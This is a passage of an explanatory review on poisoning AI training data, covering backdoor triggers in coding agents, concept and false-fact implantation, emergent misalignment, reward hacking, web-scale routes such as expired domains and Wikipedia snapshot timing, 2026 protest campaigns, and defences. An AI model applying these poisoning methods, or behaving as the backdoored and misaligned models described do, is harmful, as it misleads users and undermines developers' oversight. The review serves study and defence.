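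Hu and colleagues checked part of this by inserting the rare string at a random point in the request itself. The attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts in 12.5% of cases, close to the original 10.5%, so the attached text wasn't the problem. But the tasks were still unrelated to the harmful command.

The ordinary cue also covered many different paths, while the rare cue was always the same string. The largest model responded almost equally to paths it had seen in training and to new ones (92.2% and 92.0% after the first stage of post-training), so it had learned the general pattern. Varied examples may have taught it a more flexible rule, whether or not the words were familiar. The company's paths also fit naturally into technical documents about running scripts, unlike the rare cue's odd characters. The model may have learned a plausible connection between cue and command more easily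 than an arbitrary one.

Even without these differences, the experiment would not show that a familiar cue needs less poison. The large gap appeared at about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the ordinary string never worked in the fully trained 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter agents. In the largest model, Hu and colleagues didn't test the ordinary string at any dose between 250 and about 500,000 documents.

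Evidence from other studies on trigger rarity is mixed. The DNA and code experiments favour rare tokens, but *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that backdoors passed more easily between models when their trigger tokens were common in the transfer data. Lai and colleagues chose phrases that are rare in pretraining data but common in post-training data, so that the trigger would appear often during reinforcement learning. Rarity may make a cue easier to plant, but the cue may be easier to preserve if it recurs in later training.

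The company's file paths could have some of the advantages of both familiar and rare cues. Their parts are familiar, but the combination may be uncommon in web text, so few clean examples would have counteracted the poison. This is a guess, because Hu and colleagues don't report how common such paths were in the clean data. Isolating the effect of familiarity would require putting both cues in the same requests, giving each the same number of variants and repeating the experiment at several doses of poison.

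The ordinary string makes a backdoor harder to separate from everyday use. An employee of the named company could set it off with a routine request, much as a person in a hat could fool the classifier trained on cats in hats. Hu and colleagues measured only whether the agent wrote the harmful command, not whether the poison had changed the models' other associations with the company.

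## Language models: changing what a concept or fact means

A backdoor changes a model's answers only when its trigger appears. To misinform people who ask ordinary questions, such as whether regulators approved a medicine, an attacker has to change the answers the model gives without a trigger. The model has usually already learned the truth from unpoisoned text. Most research on this kind of change involves fine-tuning finished models, often for purposes unrelated to attacks.

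### Tying a meaningless word to a concept

In August 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described in *Concept Poisoning* a way to study models by deliberately planting associations in them. They trained a model to connect a concept, such as lying, with something irrelevant, such as a colour or a nonsense word. If that word later became more probable in the model's output, this might reveal that the concept was active inside the model, even when a direct question would get a misleading answer.

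In one experiment, the researchers first gave GPT-4.1 mini a backdoor that made it answer rudely when a trigger appeared. They then fine-tuned it to begin its answer with a meaningless token whenever the user supplied a rude passage. This fine-tuning data never included the trigger, and the model's own answers in it were always polite. The researchers then asked the model 100 factual questions with and without the trigger. A higher probability of the token predicted a rude answer, with an AUC of 0.787 (chance is 0.5). A control model trained to associate the token with excessive enthusiasm did not show this effect.

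The association had therefore spread from other people's rudeness to the model's own. The researchers didn't compare the token with simpler predictors, and they noticed that openings such as "Look" and "Yeah" also became more common before a rude answer.

They were most interested in whether a model can tell that someone is testing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to connect one nonsense word with evaluation and another with ordinary use, using texts that discussed both ideas without giving examples of either. They then compared the two words' probabilities on datasets typical of tests or of ordinary use. This comparison classified about 65% of cases correctly. Accuracy was 67% when they used fragments of "evaluation" and "deployment" instead of the nonsense words.

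When the researchers swapped the two nonsense words and trained again, accuracy fell to 50%. Before any training, GPT-4.1 already preferred one of the words when it answered common test questions, and in the original version this happened to be the word for evaluation. This preference may therefore have produced much of the 65%. The poison may work only when it agrees with a tendency the model already has, or the model may have learned very little from the poison in either version.

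Other experiments gave mixed results:

- The researchers tied a token to passages that hinted at Australia. They then gave the model clues about an unnamed animal and told it to reply only "OK". A clue that pointed to the echidna, an egg-laying mammal found in Australia and New Guinea, raised the token's probability. This probability was only about one in ten billion, but it separated prompts with the clue from prompts without it almost perfectly (AUC 0.99).
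- A version that tied words to truth and lies detected deliberately wrong answers with an AUC of 0.87 in a recent run.
- Adding a cue to prompts worked less well. Unusual spaces tied to the subject of AI made a model talk about AI more, though they may simply have made AI-related phrases more likely. An attempt to make a model treat a test as ordinary use failed, because training on so much text about evaluation had made it more likely to call anything an evaluation.

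Betley and colleagues stopped this work because their results outside toy settings were weak and the training altered the model they wanted to study. Simpler methods also worked to some extent, such as comparing the tiny probabilities that an unmodified model assigns to "evaluation" and "deployment". They had no good deceptive model to test their lie detector on, and there were too many possible cues and training sets to search.

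The experiments attach a label to rudeness without changing what rudeness means, and the researchers didn't intend to redefine it. The experiments measured only output probabilities, so they provide no direct evidence about whether the model's representation of rudeness changed.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Calling everything an evaluation was a side effect of training on a narrow subject. Earlier in 2025, Betley and other colleagues had discovered a much larger side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how a language model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Presenting the same code as material for a security course removed most of the effect, so the model had responded both to the code and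 to what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote them.

The 2026 paper traces this change to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity. These directions existed before the fine-tuning, and the paper links them to a persona, a character that the model can adopt. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without such training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the effect stronger.

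This is good evidence that narrow data can change a model's behaviour broadly by strengthening something the model already represents. The result resembles the idea that attackers exploit existing shortcuts, since adopting a familiar persona may be an easier way to fit the examples than learning a special rule about code. However, the experiment identified which directions carry the change and didn't test whether their familiarity reduces the number of examples needed. The change also affects the model's behaviour more than the meaning of any concept. For example, a model that praises dictators may still represent dictators much as it did before.

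Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. When training and test questions produced overlapping activity, fine-tuning tended to shift that activity in similar ways. Where a change spreads may therefore depend on which inputs the model already represents similarly, much as a fixed text encoder helps a change to "dog" reach "puppy" in an image generator.

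However, broad effects can be hard to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. Its benchmark also measures lost ability and incoherence separately, because a damaged model can give bad answers without having learned anything in particular. Image generators have a similar problem when poisoning many concepts makes them worse at drawing everything.

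### How invented documents implant a false fact

Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of whether a model has absorbed a specific falsehood. They start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, with supporting details and consequences. A language model turns this description into thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tune another model on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

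They did this for 24 false facts. They ran most of the tests on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, but used a smaller Llama model for the strict probe, which checks for any consistent internal difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Behaviour after training | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually treated as true | Detected none |
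| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually treated as true | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually treated as true | Detected |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used in some answers, often rejected under scrutiny | Detected |

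The recent events passed every test, but they are the weakest evidence of redefinition because no text in the original training data contradicted them and many were already plausible to the model before fine-tuning. They are closer to added associations, whereas the older events and technical errors had to replace something the model had learned.

One of the older events was the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The documents claimed that the drug had excellent trial results and won unanimous approval from the FDA, the US drug regulator. In fact, the approval was controversial, and the drug was later recalled. One model trained on such documents brought up Relyvrio when a user asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made such irrelevant mentions less common.

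The implanted beliefs affected answers far removed from the content of the training documents. Training a model on a false law of gravity changed its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Most implanted beliefs also survived four rounds of argument with a second language model, during which the trained model sometimes cited invented details from the documents. Letting another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer before answering made no consistent difference, and the model switched between the true and false versions during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

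These results meet all three conditions for redefinition, at least for the facts that the strict probe couldn't detect and that contradicted earlier training data. For the others, the probe's evidence is ambiguous. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, so it may have detected the documents' style rather than disbelief.

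### Which facts resist

A fact's initial probability predicted well whether the training would work. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model, before this training, assigned to each false answer in a multiple-choice test. That probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility, from one to ten, were less predictive.

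This fits the extended counting model, in which the amount of poison needed depends on how much a change would increase errors on clean data. Changing a golfer's decision affects few other predictions, but changing the law of gravity conflicts with what the language model has learned about orbits, tides and falling objects. The language model can reduce that conflict by using the false law only in some contexts, which may be why its belief in the inverse cube law was only partial.

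The number of documents also mattered. Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000, and false beliefs typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000, or about one to five million tokens. Adding more documents continued to help when the false claim contradicted basic knowledge. The lower end of this range is eight times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a gibberish backdoor, but the comparison is rough because Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on data in which half the documents supported the false claim, whereas the backdoor documents were a tiny part of a pretraining dataset. These results don't show how many documents it would take to change the same fact during pretraining.

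When the researchers replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases, the model did just as well on direct questions about the false fact, but much worse on tasks that depended on it indirectly. A model can evidently learn an answer through repetition without connecting it to related knowledge. The image generator that drew one memorised cat whenever someone asked for a dog had a similar limitation.

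Consistency and clear repetition of the claim mattered much more than how realistic the documents were. The original Llama model rated most of them as highly likely to have been written by a language model, yet training on them changed its answers. Replacing the fictional experts and institutions with real, well-known ones made no difference. A warning at the top of each document, saying that someone had inserted it to make a model believe something false, weakened only the beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge.

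Training on conversations in which an instruction told the model to pretend that the fact was true did prevent a belief from forming. This training probably affected how the model plays a role and left its normal answers unchanged. By contrast, after ordinary training on the documents, each model rated documents about its own false fact as more realistic than the original model had. The models rated documents about some plausible facts, including the drug approval, as more realistic than a sample of real web pages.

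In several families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models learned false facts at least as well as the smaller ones.

### How deep the change goes

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) supports the claim that these documents alter a model internally, but also reports unintended damage. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They used a tool that translates internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect" while the model discussed a false fact. These words appeared for falsehoods that the model had not been trained on, but not for its own implanted fact. The training had therefore changed how the model handled that claim without generally impairing its ability to recognise falsehoods.

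The same training did weaken another general ability, telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various things, such as Hogwarts or an invented river, were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact did worse at this than before, although their scores on general tests of knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed. Some of what looks like the spread of a false belief could therefore be a reduced ability to tell real things from invented ones.

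The main purpose of their study was to train one model to believe any fact placed in its instructions, using documents about thousands of false facts. With 10,000 training facts, the model treated a new false fact as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before training. Its beliefs were less stable under pressure than those of models trained on a single fact. They also depended on the instructions, so the concepts themselves may not have changed in ordinary use.

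*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a failed attempt to change what reward hacking means to a model. Reward hacking is exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored, and training a model to do it can cause emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. If the model had fully absorbed this idea, learning to reward hack shouldn't have made it misaligned in other ways. The documents didn't prevent the misalignment, although they contained about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for each fact.

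This suggests that changing the moral significance of a behaviour is harder than changing a fact about how a medicine was approved. Slocum and colleagues noted that they tested only isolated facts, and that systems of connected beliefs or values might behave differently. But the two studies measured different things, and a model can accept a statement in its answers without that statement controlling what it learns from later training.

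### Changing a concept through unrelated examples

*Thought-Transfer* used far less poison. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples, each with a question, step-by-step reasoning and an answer. They altered the reasoning in 10 chemistry examples to promote either a product or a false idea, but left the questions and correct answers unchanged. They later asked the model about subjects that none of the training questions covered.

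| What the altered reasoning promoted | Subject of the test questions | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional chemistry textbook | Learning materials for chemistry | 79 |
| The idea that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | Aromaticity, a property of some ring-shaped molecules | 34–43 |
| A particular VPN service | Online privacy | 69 |
| The idea that VPNs make people completely anonymous | Online privacy | 22 |

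The range for aromaticity reflects two ways of inserting the false idea. For both subjects, promoting a product worked much better than changing a concept with the same number of altered examples. *Thought-Transfer* suggests that correct information from pretraining competed with the false ideas. No clean text described the fictional textbook, so the result fits the prediction that concepts with less competing clean data are easier to change. But recommending a product may also be easier to learn than giving a wrong explanation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competing data.

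The false idea about aromaticity was also unstable. As the model reasoned for longer, the attack's success rate first fell by 12% because the model corrected some of its errors, but the errors returned at the longest lengths. The success rate for product recommendations stayed at about 80% throughout. The model had probably retained the correct concept alongside the false one, with its answer depending on which appeared in its reasoning.

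This attack changed the model's answers to ordinary questions without a trigger, which is a sign of redefinition. The researchers didn't test whether the false idea affected related tasks, such as predicting how a wrongly classified molecule would react, and they didn't examine the model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs usually need thousands of documents, but they set a higher standard and used a different kind of training, so a 43% success rate from 10 examples doesn't contradict their finding.

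### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated an attack closer to what an attacker could do through the web: poisoning The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. According to NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm from the resulting models.

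In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each. If all of them were about one obscure medicine, they could easily outnumber the legitimate documents on it. If they covered hundreds of common conditions, there would be only a few for each.

The amount of honest text varies greatly between medical subjects. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts how often medical terms appear in The Pile. Terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, while names of specific medicines are among the rarest. Under the counting model, a false claim about a particular medicine should need less poison than one about blood pressure.

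Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from research articles and their abstracts, which are more reliable than typical web pages. Their reliability may protect a model from misinformation less than it seems to. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the apparent credibility of a document's sources had little effect on how strongly a model absorbed its claims. If pretraining works the same way, how well research articles counter misinformation would depend mainly on their number and consistency, not their authority.

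More harmful answers are evidence that poison changed the model's behaviour in ordinary use, but not that the model acquired a particular new belief about a medicine and applied it to related questions. Many different errors can harm a patient, so the model may have absorbed specific false claims or become less reliable about medicine in general.

### The nearest thing to a measured shortcut

None of the experiments on false facts, altered reasoning or medical misinformation measured whether a model relied on a shortcut. The closest measurement is in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which covers 33 models, 20 of them trained on documents about false facts.

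They gave ordinary web text to each model before and after its narrow training and recorded the average difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. The difference reflected the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference corresponded to words about cooking, and adding more of it to the model's activity made the model write in the style of its training documents. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only talk to the models, even with ten times as many questions.

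Minder and colleagues suspected a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict those documents better by always representing the subject of cakes, whatever the input. To test this, they removed the constant signal from the trained model while it processed text:

h_new = h_trained + P(h_original − h_trained)

Here h is the model's internal activity at one position, and P keeps only the part of it that lies along the average difference. The formula replaces the trained model's activity in that direction with the original model's and leaves the rest unchanged.

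Removing the signal made all three tested models worse at predicting their training documents and two of them better at predicting unrelated text. The result on unrelated text was unclear for the third. The signal therefore has the properties of a shortcut, since it is useful in training and harmful elsewhere. But it represents the subject of the documents, not the false claim about that subject.

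If this shortcut made the false belief possible, weakening the shortcut should also weaken the belief. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about each false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web pages. Even 4,000 pages greatly weakened the traces. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, that many pages almost eliminated the traces and noticeably weakened the false belief. In the other two models, a Qwen and a Gemma, the traces faded but most of the belief remained. Slocum and colleagues also found that mixing in web pages had little effect on the depth of belief in their much larger model.

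The false belief can therefore survive without most of the shortcut, although the Llama result means the two could still be linked in some models. Adding web pages also changes the training in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the shortcut's contribution. This shortcut would probably be of little use to someone who planted documents on the web, because pretraining data cover so many subjects that representing cakes all the time wouldn't help a model.

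## Protecting training data collected from the web

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves. Someone who plants text or pictures on the web has less control, because developers choose what to collect and discard much of what they collect. Developers can try to stop planted material at each step between a web page and a training set.

### From a web page to a training set

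Collecting text usually starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), most developers use a web crawl that overlaps at least partly with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software extracts the readable text from each page, and filters remove duplicates, pages in unwanted languages and pages that look low in quality. Developers then mix the remaining text with other sources, such as books and code. They may later train the model further on newer or more specialised data, which gives an attacker another chance to insert poisoned data.

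Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would get through these steps. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they replaced the comments in saved pages with planted ones and processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

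The values were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 comments into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comments, so the attacker would have to post roughly 6,300 comments. However, the estimate assumes that every page with comments accepts new ones from an attacker, and many sites block automated posting.

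The target of 250 comes from backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged about 1,700 tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain only about 3% as much planted text, and they sit inside longer, genuine pages. It isn't known whether 250 comments would be enough for a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues tested whether such text can change a model's preferences. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the results for the largest model, before and after fine-tuning on clean conversations.

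| Poison share of pretraining tokens (%) | Preference before fine-tuning (%) | Preference after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.001 | 63.7 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 71.2 | 54.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.5 | 54.0 |

The smallest dose was about 520,000 tokens, close to the amount of text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It changed how the model treated familiar companies without requiring a trigger, though a preference between two names is a small part of what a model has learned about either company. Fine-tuning removed most of the change, whereas the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents survived clean post-training.

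### Expired web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data but didn't explain how. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do it.

The first attack exploits the way large image datasets are published. Copyright, privacy concerns and storage costs discourage maintainers from distributing the images, so they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names in those addresses later expire, and an attacker who buys one can replace the image at the listed address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will get the replacement.

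At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought expired domains that had hosted pictures for ten of them, and recorded the requests without supplying any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

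The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose which captioned pictures to replace. The new pictures don't match their captions, as in the simplest attack on image generators. In a test on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Misclassifying one image doesn't show that a whole concept changed.

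The second way is to poison the snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. Wikipedia was easier to poison in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and datasets in those languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

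The researchers searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison them, and found none. After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes. A hash is a short code computed from an image, and it no longer matches if the image changes. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

### Public campaigns in 2026

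Some people now poison data openly as a protest. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January that asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data where crawlers will find them. The data is code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's stated aim is to damage AI systems in general, so it is an availability attack rather than an attempt to redefine a concept. Landymore notes that nobody knows how many sites will take part or how easily AI companies can remove the material. If the bugs are unrelated, Krestnikov's experiments suggest that a model will learn them less readily than one consistent mistake.

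A Reddit community called r/poison also started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members post false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Reddit says it has taken no action against the community, which its spokesperson calls r/poisonai, because the posts are clearly satire. A filter that checks only grammar and spam may not remove a story about a vampiric vice president, even though a person can see that it is a joke. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, also from August, describes data poisoning as both a form of protest and a real security concern.

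Others try to influence AI answers for money. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that companies selling peptides did this by spamming a Reddit forum for "biohackers". An obscure product is a good target because there may be few honest pages about it.

### Search results and training

A chatbot can repeat a planted falsehood either because training changed the model's parameters or because search software found the false page and passed its text to the model along with the user's question. With search, the parameters stay the same, so the false answer should disappear once the search stops returning the page.

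The best-known success of r/poison almost certainly came through search results rather than model training. Posts claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and for a time DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated this to people who asked whether he was dead. By 19 August it seemed to have stopped. The feature summarises search results, and the error came and went within about ten weeks, both of which point to search, although AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the claim, which suggests training.

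In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. Although the title refers to training data, this is too fast for pretraining and is consistent with the chatbots finding the ranking through live search.

Search is probably easier to poison than training data because a planted page competes only with the few other pages that the search returns. For a topic as obscure as hot-dog-eating reporters, there may be no other pages. During training, a false claim about a famous person competes with everything else in the dataset about that person. Asking the same model again with search turned off is a simple way to tell whether a false claim came from search or training.

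Posts that mislead a chatbot through search could still affect training later, because the next crawl may collect them along with any pages that quote the chatbot's false answer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that errors can reinforce themselves when AI-written text re-enters training data without a record of its origin.

None of these incidents shows that planted web data changed a deployed model through training, and no such case has been publicly confirmed. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance issued jointly by security agencies in eight countries, states that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it names no affected model. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor may have no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and a developer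 who found one might not announce it.

### Provenance records and hashes

If a file was harmless when the maintainer recorded its hash, a hash check completely stops the expired-domain attack, whether the attacker wants to plant a trigger or redefine a concept. It does not detect a picture or page that was poisoned from the start, as NCSC-NZ also points out.

The main drawback of checking pictures against their original hashes is lost data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried to download a 2018 image dataset again. Of its 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A more tolerant hash would keep them, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to match it.

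For Wikipedia, the equivalent protection is to hold each snapshot for a while and include the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the proportion of vandalism corrected from 50% to 90%. The protection depends on editors recognising the poison, which is less likely when it is a subtle false claim in a rarely read article.

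Besides hashes, provenance records include details such as who supplied a document and how it has changed since. These can help when the data alone can't reveal whether a shortcut feature, such as hats on cats, came from an attacker. But *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) notes that modern datasets are too large and varied for developers to easily verify every source. The record for an anonymous comment may show only that nobody vouches for it.

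Graf and colleagues point out that current processing mostly evaluates pages as a whole and doesn't separate the site owner's text from what visitors add. They suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages that anyone can add to, and flagging pages where new comments appear between crawls. They haven't tested these measures. Strict versions would remove much of the informal, first-person writing that makes sites such as Reddit valuable to developers.

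### Deduplication and source limits

Deduplication removes repeated text, so it works best against an attacker who posts the same thing many times. In Graf and colleagues' test, removing duplicate documents didn't reduce the number of planted comments that got through, probably because two different pages with the same comment aren't duplicates. Fuzzy matching, which also finds near-copies, could help if developers applied it to individual passages.

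An attacker can get around this by having a language model write many different documents that make the same claim. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents implanted false facts more deeply than paraphrases did, so having to vary the text may make the attack stronger.

Deduplication can also remove accurate evidence. Suppose 400 news sites carry the same agency report that a regulator rejected a medicine, and an attacker publishes 20 differently worded pages saying that the regulator approved it. Deduplication reduces the 400 true reports to one but keeps all 20 false pages, so most of the remaining pages make the false claim.

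Limiting how many documents come from each website would restrict a single prolific attacker, but a general limit of 200 would exclude almost all of Wikipedia and still let an attacker with two websites plant 250. Limits should protect better against redefinition of a well-documented concept than against a trigger, because redefinition takes many more documents. A limit strict enough for triggers would have to apply to each subject separately to avoid discarding whole encyclopedias.

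### Content filters

Filtering can separate poison from ordinary data only if the two look different, and quality filters aren't designed to detect that difference. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, and they report no significant effect. The filters removed most of the poison only because they removed most pages with comments.

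Filters for suspicious examples can fail too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones and tested several anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example. Most configurations found none of the poison, because it looked like normal training material on the subject. The anomaly detectors flagged 2% of the data, so one that caught no poison would have discarded about 100 honest examples.

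Examining groups of documents may work better, as it did for the logos in Jang and colleagues' pictures.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which also filters the data. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from two artificial kinds of poison, one meant to produce gibberish and one made of repeated instructions, but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. This makes sense because a good rewriter keeps a page's meaning and drops whatever looks like noise. Rewriting may therefore offer useful protection against strange triggers, less against triggers that resemble normal text, and little against redefinition.

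A filter has to compare a claim with the truth to detect that it is false. This is hardest for obscure subjects, where attackers also need the fewest poisoned documents to outnumber the accurate ones.

Strict filters have drawbacks even when nobody has poisoned the data. The survey of language-model vulnerabilities warns that they can remove minority dialects and specialised technical writing. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for training data that combine different media, adds that removing more from some sources than others can change the makeup of the dataset. If a filter discards much of the clean writing on a rare subject, less remains to offset any poison the filter missed.

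### Trusted data on thinly covered subjects

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and other security agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. The counting model suggests this defense works against redefinition only if the added data are about the concept under attack.

Suppose a training set has 50 accurate documents about a medicine and 200 that falsely say it was approved. The counting model gives the false answer a probability of 80%. Adding a million pages about other subjects wouldn't change this, but adding 1,750 accurate pages about the medicine would reduce it to 10%. Image generators might need more clean data per poisoned example. Nightshade's poison amounted to about 2% of the related clean data, so resisting 100 poisoned pictures could take more than 5,000 clean ones.

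Few medicines have that many honest documents written about them, but developers could generate varied documents from a reliable statement, such as a regulator's decision. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts this way, and the method should also be able to reinforce true ones. Someone would still have to choose which facts to protect and check the statement.

Adding clean data offers little protection against a backdoor trigger unless the data contain the trigger, which the developer doesn't know. *Homeopathic Learning* describes a backdoor that worked only after clean examples were added. NSA also notes that adding clean data helps only during training and can't repair a finished model.

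### Counting sources for each concept

Developers need some way to decide which subjects are thinly covered, and the poison's share of the whole dataset doesn't help. In a presentation, Vassilev of NIST says that poisoning about 0.001% of the data is enough to cause failures. That figure is not a safe limit, because a much smaller share can be enough for an attack. In a collection of one billion documents, 0.001% is 10,000 documents, but 250 documents, or 0.000025%, are enough for a simple backdoor.

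The same 250 documents can be insignificant for one subject and dominate another, as in this invented example.

| Subject | Honest documents | Planted documents | Planted share of all data (%) | Planted share of the subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company | 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.000025 | 0.025 |
| A rare name | 50 | 250 | 0.000025 | 83 |

A better measure might be the number of independent sources for each claim about a concept. Suppose the 50 genuine documents about the rare name come from 40 organisations, while the 250 planted ones come from three websites. The false claim then appears in five times as many documents but has far fewer sources. Developers would have to count sources before deduplication, because removing duplicates can hide how many organisations published the same report.

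This proposal is inferred from the counting model and has not been tested as a defence. It extends a suggestion by Carlini and colleagues, which NSA repeats, that developers could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. Carlini and colleagues left the details to later work.

Developers would find it hard to judge whether sources are independent, because one person can buy many expired domains or post comments on thousands of sites. They might have to count all anonymous comments as a single source. Many true facts also have only one source, especially facts about small places and in languages with little text online, where Graf and colleagues expect attacks to be easier. When a subject has few independent sources, it would therefore be better to check it or add trusted data than to delete the existing data.

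Counting sources would be less useful for finding triggers, because a huge number of phrases on the web appear on only one or two sites. A developer could look for rare phrases that are repeatedly followed by the same unusual response. However, the DNA experiments suggest that the important cue may be a single token rather than the phrase a person would search for.

### Tracing answers to training examples

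Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. If a model wrongly says that a regulator approved a medicine, attribution could help its developer find the documents responsible. This approach depends on someone having already noticed the wrong answer, or on the poison forming a recognisable pattern of influence.

Khaddaj and colleagues' strongest-feature detector is based on this idea, but it needs too much computation for a modern language model. Estimates that need less computation exist for larger models, but the detector's results don't show how well those estimates would find a few hundred poisoned documents in web-scale data.

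Once somebody reports an error, attribution seems more useful against redefinition than against a backdoor, because the investigator can start from an ordinary question. With a backdoor, the investigator first has to find the trigger. In either case, finding the poisoned documents doesn't undo what the model learned from them, so the developer may have to retrain the model.

### Testing models before release

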